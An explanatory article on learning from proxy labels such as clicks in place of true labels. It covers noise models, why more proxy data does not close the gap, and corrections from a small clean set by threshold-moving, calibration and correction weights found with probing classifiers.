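# Training on proxy labels and correcting the result with a small set of true labels

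## Proxy labels, true labels and the ways they differ

A proxy label is a label that a machine-learning model learns to predict in place of the true label, which matters more but is harder to collect. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with answers, usually needs a great many answers. For many practical questions, such as whether a user was satisfied or whether two records describe the same business, nobody can supply that many. Developers therefore train on something related that their systems already record, such as a click or a matching phone number. The resulting model predicts the proxy label but may not predict the true one, in which case a small number of true labels can sometimes correct it.

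*Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a search engine whose operator wants to show results that users would rate as good. The operator gets clicks for free with every search, but gets a rating only when somebody stops to give one. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks but expert ratings for only 397,572 query-document pairs. Smaller services face the same imbalance. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of the Asta research tools left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on fewer than 2% of reports, but clicked a link in at least 15% of the reports from one of the tools, and it uses clicks as its measure of success.

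Each case x consists of a query, one result and any data the engine has about them. The true label y is 1 if the user would rate the result as good and 0 otherwise. The proxy label ỹ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The operator has millions of pairs (x, ỹ) and perhaps a few thousand pairs (x, y). The pairs with true labels form a clean set if they come from the population where the model will be used, but this condition is easier to break than it looks. For example, the thumbs on Asta reports come only from users who chose to give them. The experts in the Baidu data rated documents from among the top 1,000 candidates for a query, whereas the clicks cover only the ten or so results that users saw.

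### Probabilities, decisions and metrics

The clean probability η(x) is the probability that case x has a positive true label, P(y = 1 | x). The proxy probability η̃(x) is the probability that it has a positive proxy label, P(ỹ = 1 | x). Both can lie between 0 and 1, since people who type the same query want different things. With more than two classes, each becomes a list of probabilities, one per class, that sums to one. A class-probability model estimates these probabilities, and a decision rule turns the estimate into a prediction. The simplest rule picks the most likely class. With two classes, it predicts "good" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5.

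A confusion matrix counts how often each true class meets each prediction. Suppose that users rate 1,000 results and that a model has sorted the same 1,000 into good and not good:

| | Model predicts "good" | Model predicts "not good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate it good | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Users do not rate it good | 150 | 650 | 800 |

The true positive rate is the share of good results that the model finds, 150/200 = 0.75. The true negative rate is the share of the remaining results that it rejects, 650/800 = 0.8125. Four metrics common in work on proxy labels can be calculated from the table. The last column gives their values for a model that rejects everything.

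| Metric | Definition | This model | Always "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct predictions: (150 + 650)/1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Balanced error | Average of the two classes' error rates: (0.25 + 0.1875)/2 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| G-mean | Geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates: √(0.75 × 0.8125) | 0.78 | 0 |
| F-measure | Twice the correct "good" predictions, divided by all "good" predictions plus all good results: 300/(300 + 200) | 0.60 | 0 |

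The two models have the same accuracy, because 800 of the 1,000 results are not good and the lazy model labels all 800 correctly. People who care about a rare class therefore tend to use the other three measures.

Accuracy is an average over examples, so a training loss can approximate it one example at a time. The G-mean and the F-measure are not averages of that kind, and they belong to a wider family of metrics that a developer can measure but cannot easily write down as a loss. Jiang and colleagues placed the proxy-label problem in this family: the developer can compute the metric for any given model on a small sample with true labels, but the large training sample lacks the labels that the formula needs. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting*, kept the same set-up, and in one of their experiments a model had to predict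 whether a person in a census dataset was male from training data that recorded only whether the person was a husband. (The two papers differ in a convention that can confuse: Jiang and colleagues report one minus the G-mean, so that lower is better, and Hiranandani and colleagues report the G-mean itself.)

### Three kinds of noise

The transition matrix T describes how the proxy label differs from the true label. Its entry T_ij is the probability that a case of true class i has proxy label j, so each row sums to one. Researchers classify proxy problems by what T may depend on.

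Noise is class-conditional when the same matrix T applies to every example. Suppose users click on 60% of good results and 10% of the others, regardless of the query or the result's position on the page. The row of T for good results is then (0.6 click, 0.4 no click), and the row for the others is (0.1 click, 0.9 no click). Symmetric noise is a special case in which every class has the same error rate and the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes.

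Noise is cluster-dependent when the cases fall into groups and each group has its own T. Position on a results page creates such groups, because users look at the top of the page far more than at the bottom. Hager and colleagues found a strong position effect in the Baidu data, using four estimation methods that broadly agreed. In the standard model, the probability of a click is the probability that the user looks at a given slot times the probability that the result there is relevant. If users look at slot 1 on 90% of occasions and at slot 8 on 30%, a relevant result is clicked at those same rates in the two slots.

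Noise is instance-dependent when T can vary with the features of the case. One example comes from AI overviews, the generated summaries now shown above ordinary search results. In ordinary search, a visit of more than 30 seconds to a document counts as a sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that the same visit below an overview can be a sign of dissatisfaction, if the user went to the document for something the overview left out. It can also mean that the overview satisfied the user and made them curious about a related topic. The meaning depends on the query, the overview and the document, so no single error rate describes the proxy. The researchers therefore collected satisfaction ratings directly, for 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine.

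Papers differ in what they mean by "instance-dependent" noise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) reserves the term for noise whose rate varies with the features but not with the true class, and calls the general case, in which the rate may depend on both, instance- and label-dependent. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) uses "instance-dependent" for the general case, which is now the common usage. Islam and colleagues degraded images step by step, for instance by thickening the strokes of a handwritten 4 until it looked like a 9, and had a pool of classifiers label the results. Some popular training methods for noisy labels failed on this data, although they coped with a comparable rate of errors from unreliable raters. The kind of noise therefore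 matters too, and the overall rate of disagreement between ỹ and y is a poor guide to how much trouble a proxy will cause.

### From clean probabilities to proxy probabilities

A case acquires proxy label j by having some true class i and then drawing label j from row i of T. Adding up over the possible true classes gives

η̃_j(x) = Σ_i T_ij(x) η_i(x), or in matrix form η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀη(x).

The transpose appears because the rows of T belong to true classes, while the sum runs down a column. For two classes Menon and colleagues write the same relation with flip rates. Let ρ₁(x) be the probability that a positive case carries a negative proxy label, and ρ₀(x) the probability that a negative case carries a positive one. Then

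η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) η(x) + ρ₀(x) (1 − η(x)).

With the class-conditional click rates above, this becomes η̃ = 0.6η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.1 + 0.5η. A result that 80% of users would rate as good has a proxy probability of 0.5, and one that 70% would rate as good has 0.45, so an engine that shows only results with a proxy probability above 0.5 will hide the second result.

Solving the relation for η gives η = (η̃ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀), which in the example is (η̃ − 0.1)/0.5. Menon and colleagues assume throughout that ρ₁ + ρ₀ is less than 1, because if the two rates add up to exactly 1, η̃ no longer depends on η and η cannot be recovered. Otherwise, anyone who knows the flip rates can undo the distortion. But people rarely know them, and under instance-dependent noise they would need to know them separately for every x. A single pair of flip rates can fail even with only two clusters. Under the position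 model, a result with η = 0.8 in slot 8 has a proxy probability of 0.24, and a result with η = 0.3 in slot 1 has one of 0.27, so the worse result ranks higher. Applying the formula with the same flip rates for both slots cannot reverse that order, because the η it gives always rises with η̃ when ρ₁ + ρ₀ is less than 1.

We can also describe the problem without T, by treating the proxy-labelled examples and the clean set as two data sources that contain the same sorts of inputs but differ in the probability of each label given the input. That probability is η̃ in the proxy-labelled source and η in the clean one. Statisticians call this posterior drift, a problem in domain adaptation, which studies how to learn from one source of data for use on another. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two descriptions are equivalent if T is unrestricted. The formula above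 gives η̃ from T and η. Conversely, for any η and η̃, we can construct a suitable T by setting every row of T(x) to η̃(x). Each row then sums to 1, and T(x)ᵀη(x) equals η̃(x) because the clean probabilities also sum to 1.

In the proof's construction, the proxy label does not depend on the true class once x is known, yet the proxy data look exactly as they did before. Calling the mismatch "noise" therefore assumes nothing unless T is restricted, for example to a single matrix for all cases. Anything the noise model implies about the true labels comes from that restriction, and proxy data alone are generally not enough to check whether it holds.

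### Random error and systematic mismatch

Some of the disagreement between labels is accidental, as the word "noise" suggests, but some has other causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling by people as a form of measurement and splits an annotator's error into components. One is the difficulty of the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. Another is the annotator's stable tendency, as when someone without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time. The remaining error is situational, as when a tired or distracted person wrongly labels the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, despite knowing that it is true.

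Repeated labeling reduces some of these errors more than others. Asking the same person again averages out lapses. Asking many people averages out their individual tendencies, provided they do not all lean the same way. When an item misleads nearly everyone, asking more people does not correct the error.

Errors are even less random when the proxy measures something different from the true label, which can happen without anyone making a mistake. According to *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025), clicks on search results reflect not only the match between query and document but also the authority of the source, the quality of its content and how useful it seems to the user. Averaging a year of clicks on the same result gives its click rate, which still includes all of those influences. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025)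 calls this proxy-construct mismatch and gives as examples the use of graduation to measure academic success and readmission to measure the quality of hospital care.

Proxy labels are often wrong at different rates for different groups of people. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) defines label bias as error whose rate depends on group membership as well as on the true label, and traces it to several sources. One is human judgement, since annotators are more likely to miss hate speech when it targets the LGBTQ community. Another is instruments. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, read too high on darker skin and miss low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. A label can also measure a different concept from the intended one, as when health-care costs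 stand in for illness. In each case, a single transition matrix for everybody is the wrong model, and Li and colleagues point out that methods built on class-conditional noise assume there is no label bias.

In much of the theory, random error in a proxy does less harm than systematic error. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that a model can still learn an unbiased estimate of the outcome when the proxy differs from it by uniform random error, but error that depends on the class biases the estimate. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) adds that researchers have often assumed the error is random, although the evidence suggests otherwise in cases such as arrests as a proxy for offences. When a proxy is a by-product of another process, such as billing, policing or browsing, it is probably safer to start by assuming that the error is systematic.

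A single entry of T is not enough to distinguish a careless annotator who overlooks 40% of good results from users who click on only 60% of them, because both produce the same number. The difference shows only in how the rate of missed good results varies with x, and detecting it requires true labels from different parts of the population.

### Why more proxy data does not help by itself

Most class-probability models train by minimising cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. At a given x, the proxy label is positive a fraction η̃ of the time. A model that outputs the probability q there incurs an average loss of

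−η̃ log q − (1 − η̃) log(1 − q),

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = η̃. The true label appears nowhere in the calculation. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited proxy data therefore converges to η̃(x), and it reaches η(x) only where the two happen to coincide.

In the earlier example, 70% of users would rate the search result as good and 45% click on it. The standard error of the estimated click rate is about 0.005 after 10,000 appearances and 0.0005 after a million, but the gap between the click rate and the share of users who would rate the result as good is still 0.25.

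Zhu and colleagues prove this point for every method that learns from proxy labels alone. Let ε be the largest share of cases in which the proxy signal may be bad, meaning that the most likely class under η̃ is not the most likely under η, or that its lead under η̃ is too small compared with its lead under η. With K classes, the worst-case error exceeds the best achievable error by at least ε(K − 1)/K, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of examples grows. For two classes and ε = 10%, the part that does not shrink is five percentage points. More data of the same kind cannot lower this worst-case figure, though further assumptions about T can.

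Better prediction of the proxy can come with no gain, or a loss, on the label that matters. Hager and colleagues trained language models on the Baidu data to predict clicks, with and without corrections for position. One correction, which gives more weight to clicks in slots that users seldom look at, improved the click-prediction loss from 0.227 to 0.222. But the model's score for ordering the expert-rated documents, where higher is better, fell from 7.25 to 6.30, below the roughly 6.69 that a random order achieves. Another correction improved both numbers, so the two goals do not necessarily conflict. Still, without any tuning, BM25, an old formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, ranked the documents better than every click-trained model in the comparison. These results do not show that clicks are worthless, because experts may disagree with users about what is relevant,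 and the rated documents came from a wider pool than the clicked ones.

Evaluating a model on proxy labels is also unreliable, because the evaluation shares the labels' faults. In simulations on census data, *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) found that adding biased labels could make the accuracy gap between men and women seem to shrink while the real gap grew. When evaluated on the biased labels, the model even seemed to serve men worse, when it actually served women worse. *proxymate* (2026), which presents a software package for checking proxy metrics and its application at Meta, warns that a proxy can correlate strongly with the outcome of interest and still give systematically biased estimates of it.

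### Where a repair can enter

True labels are needed at some point, and they are easiest to use after training. A post-shift changes the decisions without changing the model, either by moving the threshold or by multiplying the class probabilities by weights. In the class-conditional click example, η = 0.5 corresponds to η̃ = 0.35, so an engine that shows results with η̃ above 0.35 makes exactly the same decisions as one that shows results with η above 0.5. The clean set has to supply only the threshold on η̃.

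A developer can instead change the training objective so that minimising it on proxy labels comes close to minimising the ordinary loss on true labels. The developer can do this by building an estimate of T into the loss or by example weighting, which makes some training examples count more than others, and uses the clean set to estimate T or the weights. Another option is to train on the proxy labels first and then continue training on the clean set, in the hope that the model has learned useful features from the proxy and that a few true labels will be enough to adapt them to the true task. All of these methods assume that the relation between ỹ and y will stay as it was in the clean set. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised, is a reason to doubt that assumption.

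The remaining option is to make no correction, which can be reasonable. If the likeliest class under η̃ is also the likeliest class under η for every case, then a model that fits the proxy perfectly makes the most accurate decisions possible, and an adjustment estimated from a few hundred labels can only add error. Zhu and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for every possible η only when the noise at each x is symmetric and leaves the true class as the most probable label. For a particular η, it can hold under much messier noise, but whether it does has to be tested on the proxy in use.

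## Moving the decision threshold after training

The simplest post-shift moves a single threshold. The developer runs the proxy-trained model on the clean set and sorts the cases by predicted probability. Any point between two neighbouring cases is a candidate threshold. The developer uses the true labels to compute the metric at each candidate and keeps the best one. A clean set of 1,000 cases has at most 1,001 thresholds that lead to different decisions on it, so the search takes very little computation.

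Searching for a new threshold is a good first correction to try because it needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model that the developer cannot retrain. The search evaluates the metric directly, so it requires neither the flip rates nor a version of the metric that could serve as a training loss. It also fits a single number, which leaves little room to overfit a small clean set. Under class-conditional noise, only the threshold needs correcting in a model that has learned the proxy probabilities well.

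### Why one number can be enough

Under class-conditional noise, the flip rates are the same for every case. Papers on the subject usually write ρ₊ for the false-negative rate (ρ₁ above) and ρ₋ for the false-positive rate (ρ₀ above), and the earlier relation between the two probabilities then becomes

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋.

This is a straight line in η, and it slopes upwards as long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ is less than 1. A case with a higher clean probability than another therefore also has a higher proxy probability. The noise squeezes and shifts the probabilities but keeps the cases in order, so every threshold t on η has an exact counterpart on η̃:

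η > t exactly when η̃ > (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)t + ρ₋.

The threshold on η that maximizes accuracy is 0.5, and the equivalent threshold on the probability of a positive proxy label simplifies to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. In the search example, where ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the equivalent threshold is (1 − 0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35.

| Share of users who would rate the result as good (η) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
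| Share who click (η̃) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The usual threshold of 0.5 on click probability therefore amounts to a threshold of 0.8 on η. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived the general formula for this threshold, (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which here gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. They based one of their two methods on the observation that the best classifiers for the noisy and true labels differ only in their threshold on η. They put the corrected threshold into the training loss as a weight and noted that cross-validation can tune this single parameter without knowledge of the flip rates. If the two flip rates are equal, the formula gives 0.5 and the threshold does not need to move.

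*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) extends the result to any metric that is a weighted sum of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Suppose that showing a bad result does three times as much damage as hiding a good one. Showing a result is then worthwhile when η > 3(1 − η), which means η > 0.75, and the matching threshold on click probability is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475. The best threshold for the F-measure has no simple formula, but a search over the clean set can find it.

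A threshold that is slightly off does little harm. If the search returns 0.37 instead of 0.35, the engine wrongly hides the results with η between 0.5 and 0.54. Hiding a result with η = 0.54 is a mistake for 54% of users, compared with 46% for showing it, so the wrong choice adds at most eight percentage points to the error on those few results and nothing on the rest. This is a large part of why small clean sets can work. With 1,000 clean cases, the standard error of a measured error rate of 25% is about 1.4 percentage points. That is too large to tell neighbouring thresholds apart, but their error rates are usually nearly the same.

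The argument also holds when the relationship is not a straight line, as long as η̃ rises whenever η does. Each threshold on η then has a matching threshold on η̃, and the search can find it even if the curve is unknown. The argument fails when the noise changes the order of cases, as position on the results page can.

### Balanced error and the proxy's base rate

For balanced error, which weights the two classes' error rates equally, the developer can find the best threshold without any true labels. Labelling a case positive avoids a missed positive with probability η and causes a false alarm with probability 1 − η. Balanced error weights each missed positive in proportion to 1/π and each false alarm in proportion to 1/(1 − π), where π is the base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive. The positive label is therefore better when η/π > (1 − η)/(1 − π), which simplifies to η > π,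 so the best threshold is the base rate.

Averaging the equation for η̃ over all cases gives the proxy's base rate, the share of cases with a positive proxy label:

π̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)π + ρ₋.

The same line maps η to η̃ and π to π̃, so η > π exactly when η̃ > π̃. The developer can compute π̃ directly from the proxy data. In the search example, it is the overall click rate.

If 20% of 1,000 results are good, the 200 good ones get 120 clicks and the other 800 get 80. The total is 200 clicks, so the proxy base rate is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.2 on both scales. The thresholds match only because of these particular rates. If 40% of the results were good, they would get 240 clicks and the rest would get 60, and a threshold of 0.3 on η̃ would select the same results as a threshold of 0.4 on η.

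Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved something stronger, which holds for every classifier and not only the best one. Let α be the share of proxy-positive cases that are really negative, and β the share of proxy-negative cases that are really positive. Then

balanced error on proxy labels = (1 − α − β) × balanced error on true labels + (α + β)/2.

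The model in the earlier confusion matrix has a balanced error of 0.219 on ratings. Of the 200 clicked results, 80 are not good, so α = 0.4. Of the 800 unclicked results, 80 are good, so β = 0.1. The formula therefore gives a balanced error on clicks of 0.5 × 0.219 + 0.25 = 0.359. A direct count agrees, since the model misses 95 of the 200 clicked results and accepts 195 of the 800 unclicked ones, and these two error rates average 0.359. The error on clicks is much higher than the real error, but the two rise and fall together, so whichever of two classifiers has the lower balanced error on clicks also has the lower one on ratings.

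The area under the ROC curve has the same property, but accuracy has it only in special cases, such as equal flip rates. The area under the curve is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Menon and colleagues proved that balanced error is the only metric of its kind whose best threshold depends on the proxy's base rate alone, however the labels are corrupted. A developer who cares about accuracy or the F-measure therefore needs more information, and a clean set is the most direct source.

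The developer can also estimate the flip rates from the range of the model's predicted probabilities, assuming that some case is certainly positive and another certainly negative. Under that assumption, the lowest value of η̃ is ρ₋ and the highest is 1 − ρ₊. In the table above, the click probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, and it never exceeds 0.6 because even a perfect result goes unclicked 40% of the time. The threshold for accuracy is the midpoint of this range, (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. The estimate depends heavily on the model. A linear logistic regression can output probabilities close to 1 whatever the flip rates are, so its range may be unrelated to them. Menon and colleagues recommend using a flexible model, and taking the 1% and 99% quantiles in place of the extremes.

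They tested both ideas by flipping training labels at random, 100 times for each pair of flip rates, and scoring the models on clean test labels. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Spambase (emails) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Data and flip rates (ρ₊, ρ₋) | Balanced error, threshold at proxy base rate | Ordinary error, estimated flip rates | Ordinary error, known flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
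| Spambase, no noise | 6.93 | 6.52 | 6.52 |
| Spambase, (0.1, 0.2) | 7.66 | 7.51 | 7.48 |
| Spambase, (0.2, 0.4) | 10.52 | 10.82 | 10.26 |
| MNIST, no noise | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| MNIST, (0.2, 0.4) | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.05 |

Classifiers performed almost as well with estimated flip rates as with known ones. The noise itself hurt performance more, even on balanced error, because the immunity applies to the best possible classifier, which training on a finite sample only approximates. When the noise compresses the range of η to half its width, as in the click example, an error of 0.05 in the estimate of η̃ becomes an error of 0.1 in η. The bound on the extra balanced error correspondingly includes a factor of 1/(1 − α − β). All of these experiments used noise constructed to be class-conditional, so they show that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often real proxies satisfy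 it.

### Several classes

With two classes, moving the threshold is the same as multiplying the two class probabilities by weights and picking the larger product. A threshold of 0.35 on the click probability is equivalent to multiplying that probability by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and leaving the other unchanged. With more classes, the natural extension is to give each class i a weight w_i and predict the class with the largest w_i η̃_i(x).

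Searching over all the multipliers at once would be impractical for ten classes, so Hiranandani and colleagues find them by comparing two classes at a time. They fix one class as a reference and run a separate search for each of the others, which takes nine searches for ten classes. In each search, they consider a classifier that predicts only the reference class or the other class, vary the relative weight between the two in steps of 0.0001, and keep the ratio that gives the best value of the metric on the clean set.

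One experiment used this method as a baseline on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It kept the true labels for 2% of the training images and corrupted the rest, relabelling birds as planes, trucks as automobiles and deer as horses with probability 0.6, and swapping cats and dogs at the same rate. Multipliers fitted on the clean 2% raised accuracy from 0.582 to 0.733. The standard deviation across five random splits also rose from 0.007 to 0.044, so the gain depended a good deal on which images were in the clean set.

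The multipliers can repair only part of this noise, even if every image clearly belongs to one class and the model has learned the proxy probabilities perfectly. In that ideal case, a photograph of a bird gets 0.6 for plane and 0.4 for bird, so the uncorrected model calls it a plane. Any bird multiplier more than 1.5 times the plane multiplier corrects this, and planes are still classified correctly because their bird probability is zero. A cat gets 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and a dog gets the reverse. Classifying cats correctly requires a cat multiplier more than 1.5 times the dog multiplier, and classifying dogs correctly requires the reverse, so no choice of multipliers gets both right. The uncorrected model is right about five of the ten classes, and the best multipliers make it right about nine.

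The exactness of the two-class result does not fully carry over to more than two classes, because solving for η then generally requires adding and subtracting the proxy probabilities of different classes, and multipliers only rescale them.

### What calibration adds

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20 of every 100 cases to which it gives a probability of 0.2 should be positive. Calibration therefore depends on which label defines a positive case. A model trained on clicks can be perfectly calibrated for clicks but badly calibrated for satisfaction. Among the cases where it outputs 0.35, for instance, 35% of users might click while 50% are satisfied.

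Calibration makes no difference when a single threshold is chosen by search. If an overconfident model outputs 0.2 wherever the true click probability is 0.35, but still ranks the cases in the right order, the search picks 0.2 and the decisions are the same. Multipliers can also correct a distortion that raises every class probability to the same power and rescales the results. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a formula, because 0.35 is the right threshold only if the model's outputs are click probabilities. It also matters for methods that calculate correction weights instead of searching for them. Hiranandani and colleagues prove a bound for their own such method, with one term proportional to the average error in the model's proxy probabilities. When they applied the method to successive snapshots of a logistic regression during training, accuracy improved as the snapshots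 got better at predicting the proxy. They suggest that calibrating the base model would probably help further. Calibration would not make up for a poor model, though, because a model that outputs the overall click rate for every result is calibrated but can't be used to distinguish between results.

A developer can also use the clean set to calibrate the model to the true label, by fitting a curve that converts, for example, a click probability of 0.35 into a satisfaction probability of 0.5. Developers usually require the curve to rise throughout, which preserves the model's ordering of cases. A threshold of 0.5 on the calibrated output is then equivalent to a threshold of 0.35 on the original output. Because the curve covers every threshold, the operator can move from 0.5 to 0.75 on the calibrated scale without a new search if bad results become more harmful.

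Fitting a whole calibration curve takes more clean labels than estimating a single point on it. In *Improving Model Probability Calibration by Integration of Large Data Sources*, Sergazinov, Chen and colleagues simulated calibration with 100 or 200 clean cases and found that the fitted curve became much less stable as the clean sample shrank or positives became rarer. Their application is marketing, where the true label is whether a customer would buy without any advertising. Often fewer than 1% of customers would, so a clean set of 1,000 might contain fewer than ten positives. Having so few positives also makes it hard to choose a single threshold, because ten cases are too few to estimate a true positive rate well.

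Their remedy also uses the proxy data. Most customers see the advertising, and their purchases are a biased label. The researchers assume that a customer who did not buy after seeing an advertisement would not have bought without it, so only the labels of buyers are in doubt. Their algorithm fits one calibration curve to the clean labels and another to the biased ones. It uses both curves to estimate the probability that the advertisement caused each observed purchase, then refits the first curve to all the data using those estimates. It repeats the estimation and refitting until the curve stops changing. In the simulations, the result varied less than a curve fitted to the clean cases alone. This improvement depends on the assumption about non-buyers, which would fail if some advertisements discouraged people from buying.

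### Results with real proxies

Jiang and colleagues tested threshold-moving on two naturally occurring proxies, rather than proxies created by flipping labels. One dataset, from a large internet company, contained 11,560 pairs of business descriptions. The true label was whether the two descriptions referred to the same business, and the proxy was whether they had the same phone number. A logistic regression trained on the proxy had a test error of 0.340. Choosing its threshold on cases with true labels cut the error by about a quarter, to 0.251. The two versions of the paper's own method, which adapts the training loss, had errors of 0.256 and 0.236.

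On the Adult census data, the true label was whether a person was female and the proxy was whether the person was recorded as a wife. The new threshold reduced the error only from 0.333 to 0.322. About a third of the people in this dataset are women, so 0.333 is roughly the error of a model that labels everybody male. The gain was probably small because the proxy gives unmarried women the same label as men, so a threshold low enough to include them would also include many men. Hiranandani and colleagues used being a husband as a proxy for being male and also found a modest effect. Tuning the threshold on a clean 1% of the data raised the G-mean from 0.654 to 0.672.

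Threshold-moving also did well in experiments where the labels were correct but the metric was awkward. Jiang and colleagues computed the F-measure separately for two groups of people or businesses and averaged the two. Tuning the threshold raised this average from 0.560 to 0.631 on reoffending data and from 0.467 to 0.536 on credit default data. Both were the best results among the five methods compared, some of which the researchers had designed for such metrics. On the business and Adult data, where the untuned model was already close to the best, tuning lowered the score by 0.004. In an experiment by Hiranandani and colleagues, the developer could only submit predictions and receive a fairness score, without seeing the formula or anyone's gender. Tuning one threshold against that score raised it from 0.736 to 0.812.

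Jiang and colleagues concluded from results like these that post-shift should be a required baseline in any experiment on optimising a custom metric. They point out that for many metrics, a suitable threshold on the correct class probabilities is optimal in theory, and that a threshold can be chosen to maximise the true metric directly, whereas their own method has to use substitute losses. The recommendation seems right for proxy labels too, because a paper that compares an elaborate correction only with the uncorrected model may be reporting a gain that changing the threshold alone would have produced.

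They argue that threshold-moving is limited because a threshold has only one degree of freedom. They illustrated this with simulated points in a plane, where the positives, 10% of the total, lay between two clusters of negatives. Logistic regression labelled everything negative and so scored 1.000 on one minus the G-mean, the worst possible result. Moving the threshold improved this to 0.848, and their own method, which also used a straight boundary, reached 0.803. Changing the threshold of a linear model shifts the boundary without rotating it, so it can't correct a boundary that points in the wrong direction. Threshold-moving also fell clearly behind when they added noise to the features of only one of two groups, because both groups had to use the same threshold.

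The obvious response is to give each group its own threshold. In the earlier example, users look at slot 1 on 90% of occasions and at slot 8 on 30%, so the right thresholds on click probability are 0.45 for slot 1 and 0.15 for slot 8. But 500 clean labels spread evenly over ten slots leave only 50 for setting each threshold.

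## Learning correction weights from the clean set without retraining

Ten slots need ten thresholds, and the developer cannot always tune them one at a time because a metric such as the F-measure depends on all ten together. Trying every combination of 20 values for each would take about 10 trillion trials. Hiranandani and colleagues calculate a set of correction weights instead. They measure the metric on the clean set for a few deliberately crude classifiers, solve a system of linear equations for the weights, and multiply the trained model's class probabilities by them. This leaves the model unchanged and allows different corrections for different kinds of case.

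The correction weights are first defined as weights on examples. Suppose a classifier scores W_i(x) when it predicts class i for an example with features x and proxy label i, and zero otherwise. If every classifier's average score on the proxy data equalled its true metric, the classifier with the highest average score would also be the best one on the true labels. At a given x, the proxy label is i with probability η̃_i(x), so predicting i scores W_i(x)η̃_i(x) on average, and the best prediction is the class with the largest product. A developer who already has a model of η̃ therefore needs only the weights to find this classifier, with no further training.

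### From probes to weights

The method is simplest when the metric is a weighted sum over the classes. Each class's term is the share of all cases that truly belong to that class and are classified correctly, multiplied by a fixed coefficient for the class. If every coefficient is 1, the metric is accuracy.

Separate weights for every x would need far more true labels than a clean set contains. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore build the weights from a few fixed functions:

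W_i(x) = Σ_ℓ α_i^ℓ φ^ℓ(x).

The developer chooses the basis functions φ^ℓ, which take values between 0 and 1, and the method finds the coefficients α. A single basis function equal to 1 everywhere gives every case the same class multipliers. If the cases fall into clusters, such as slots on the results page, φ^ℓ can be 1 inside cluster ℓ and 0 outside it, so each cluster gets its own multipliers. With soft clusters, φ^ℓ falls gradually with distance from a centre, so a case between two centres gets a blend of their multipliers. With L basis functions and K classes, there are LK coefficients to find. For example, ten slots and two classes require 20.

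For any classifier h, let Φ_i^ℓ[h] be the share of proxy examples that lie in cluster ℓ, have proxy label i and get the prediction i from h. (With soft clusters, each example counts in proportion to φ^ℓ.) The coefficients should satisfy

Σ_ℓ Σ_i α_i^ℓ Φ_i^ℓ[h] = the true metric of h.

The developer can compute every Φ from the proxy data and estimate the right-hand side from the clean set, which leaves only the α's unknown. Each classifier gives one linear equation, so LK classifiers give enough to solve for all the α's. Hiranandani and colleagues call these classifiers probing classifiers and write the system as Σα = E, where the matrix Σ has one row of proxy statistics per probing classifier and E lists the classifiers' scores on the clean set. The solution is α = Σ⁻¹E.

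No case needs both a proxy label and a true label, because the left side uses only proxy labels and the right side only true ones. Some other methods need both labels for the same case and have to work around not having them. For example, *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) trains a second output of the network to predict proxy labels, then uses that output to simulate proxy labels for the clean cases. It learns to correct labels from the resulting pairs while it retrains the model.

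The probes have to differ enough. If two make nearly the same predictions, their equations are nearly the same, and a small sampling error in the clean set becomes a large error in the weights. In theory, the best probe for cluster ℓ and class i has a high value of its own statistic Φ_i^ℓ and low values of all the others. Finding such probes is another optimisation problem, so Hiranandani and colleagues used a shortcut in their experiments, which they found "surprisingly effective". They take a base classifier and, for cases in cluster ℓ, override its prediction with probability ε and predict class i instead. With ε = 1 and a single basis function, each probe predicts its own class i for every case.

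The calculation takes little compute. Each probe only changes predictions that the model has already made, and the largest remaining step is solving LK equations. For a deep network, training the original model takes nearly all the time.

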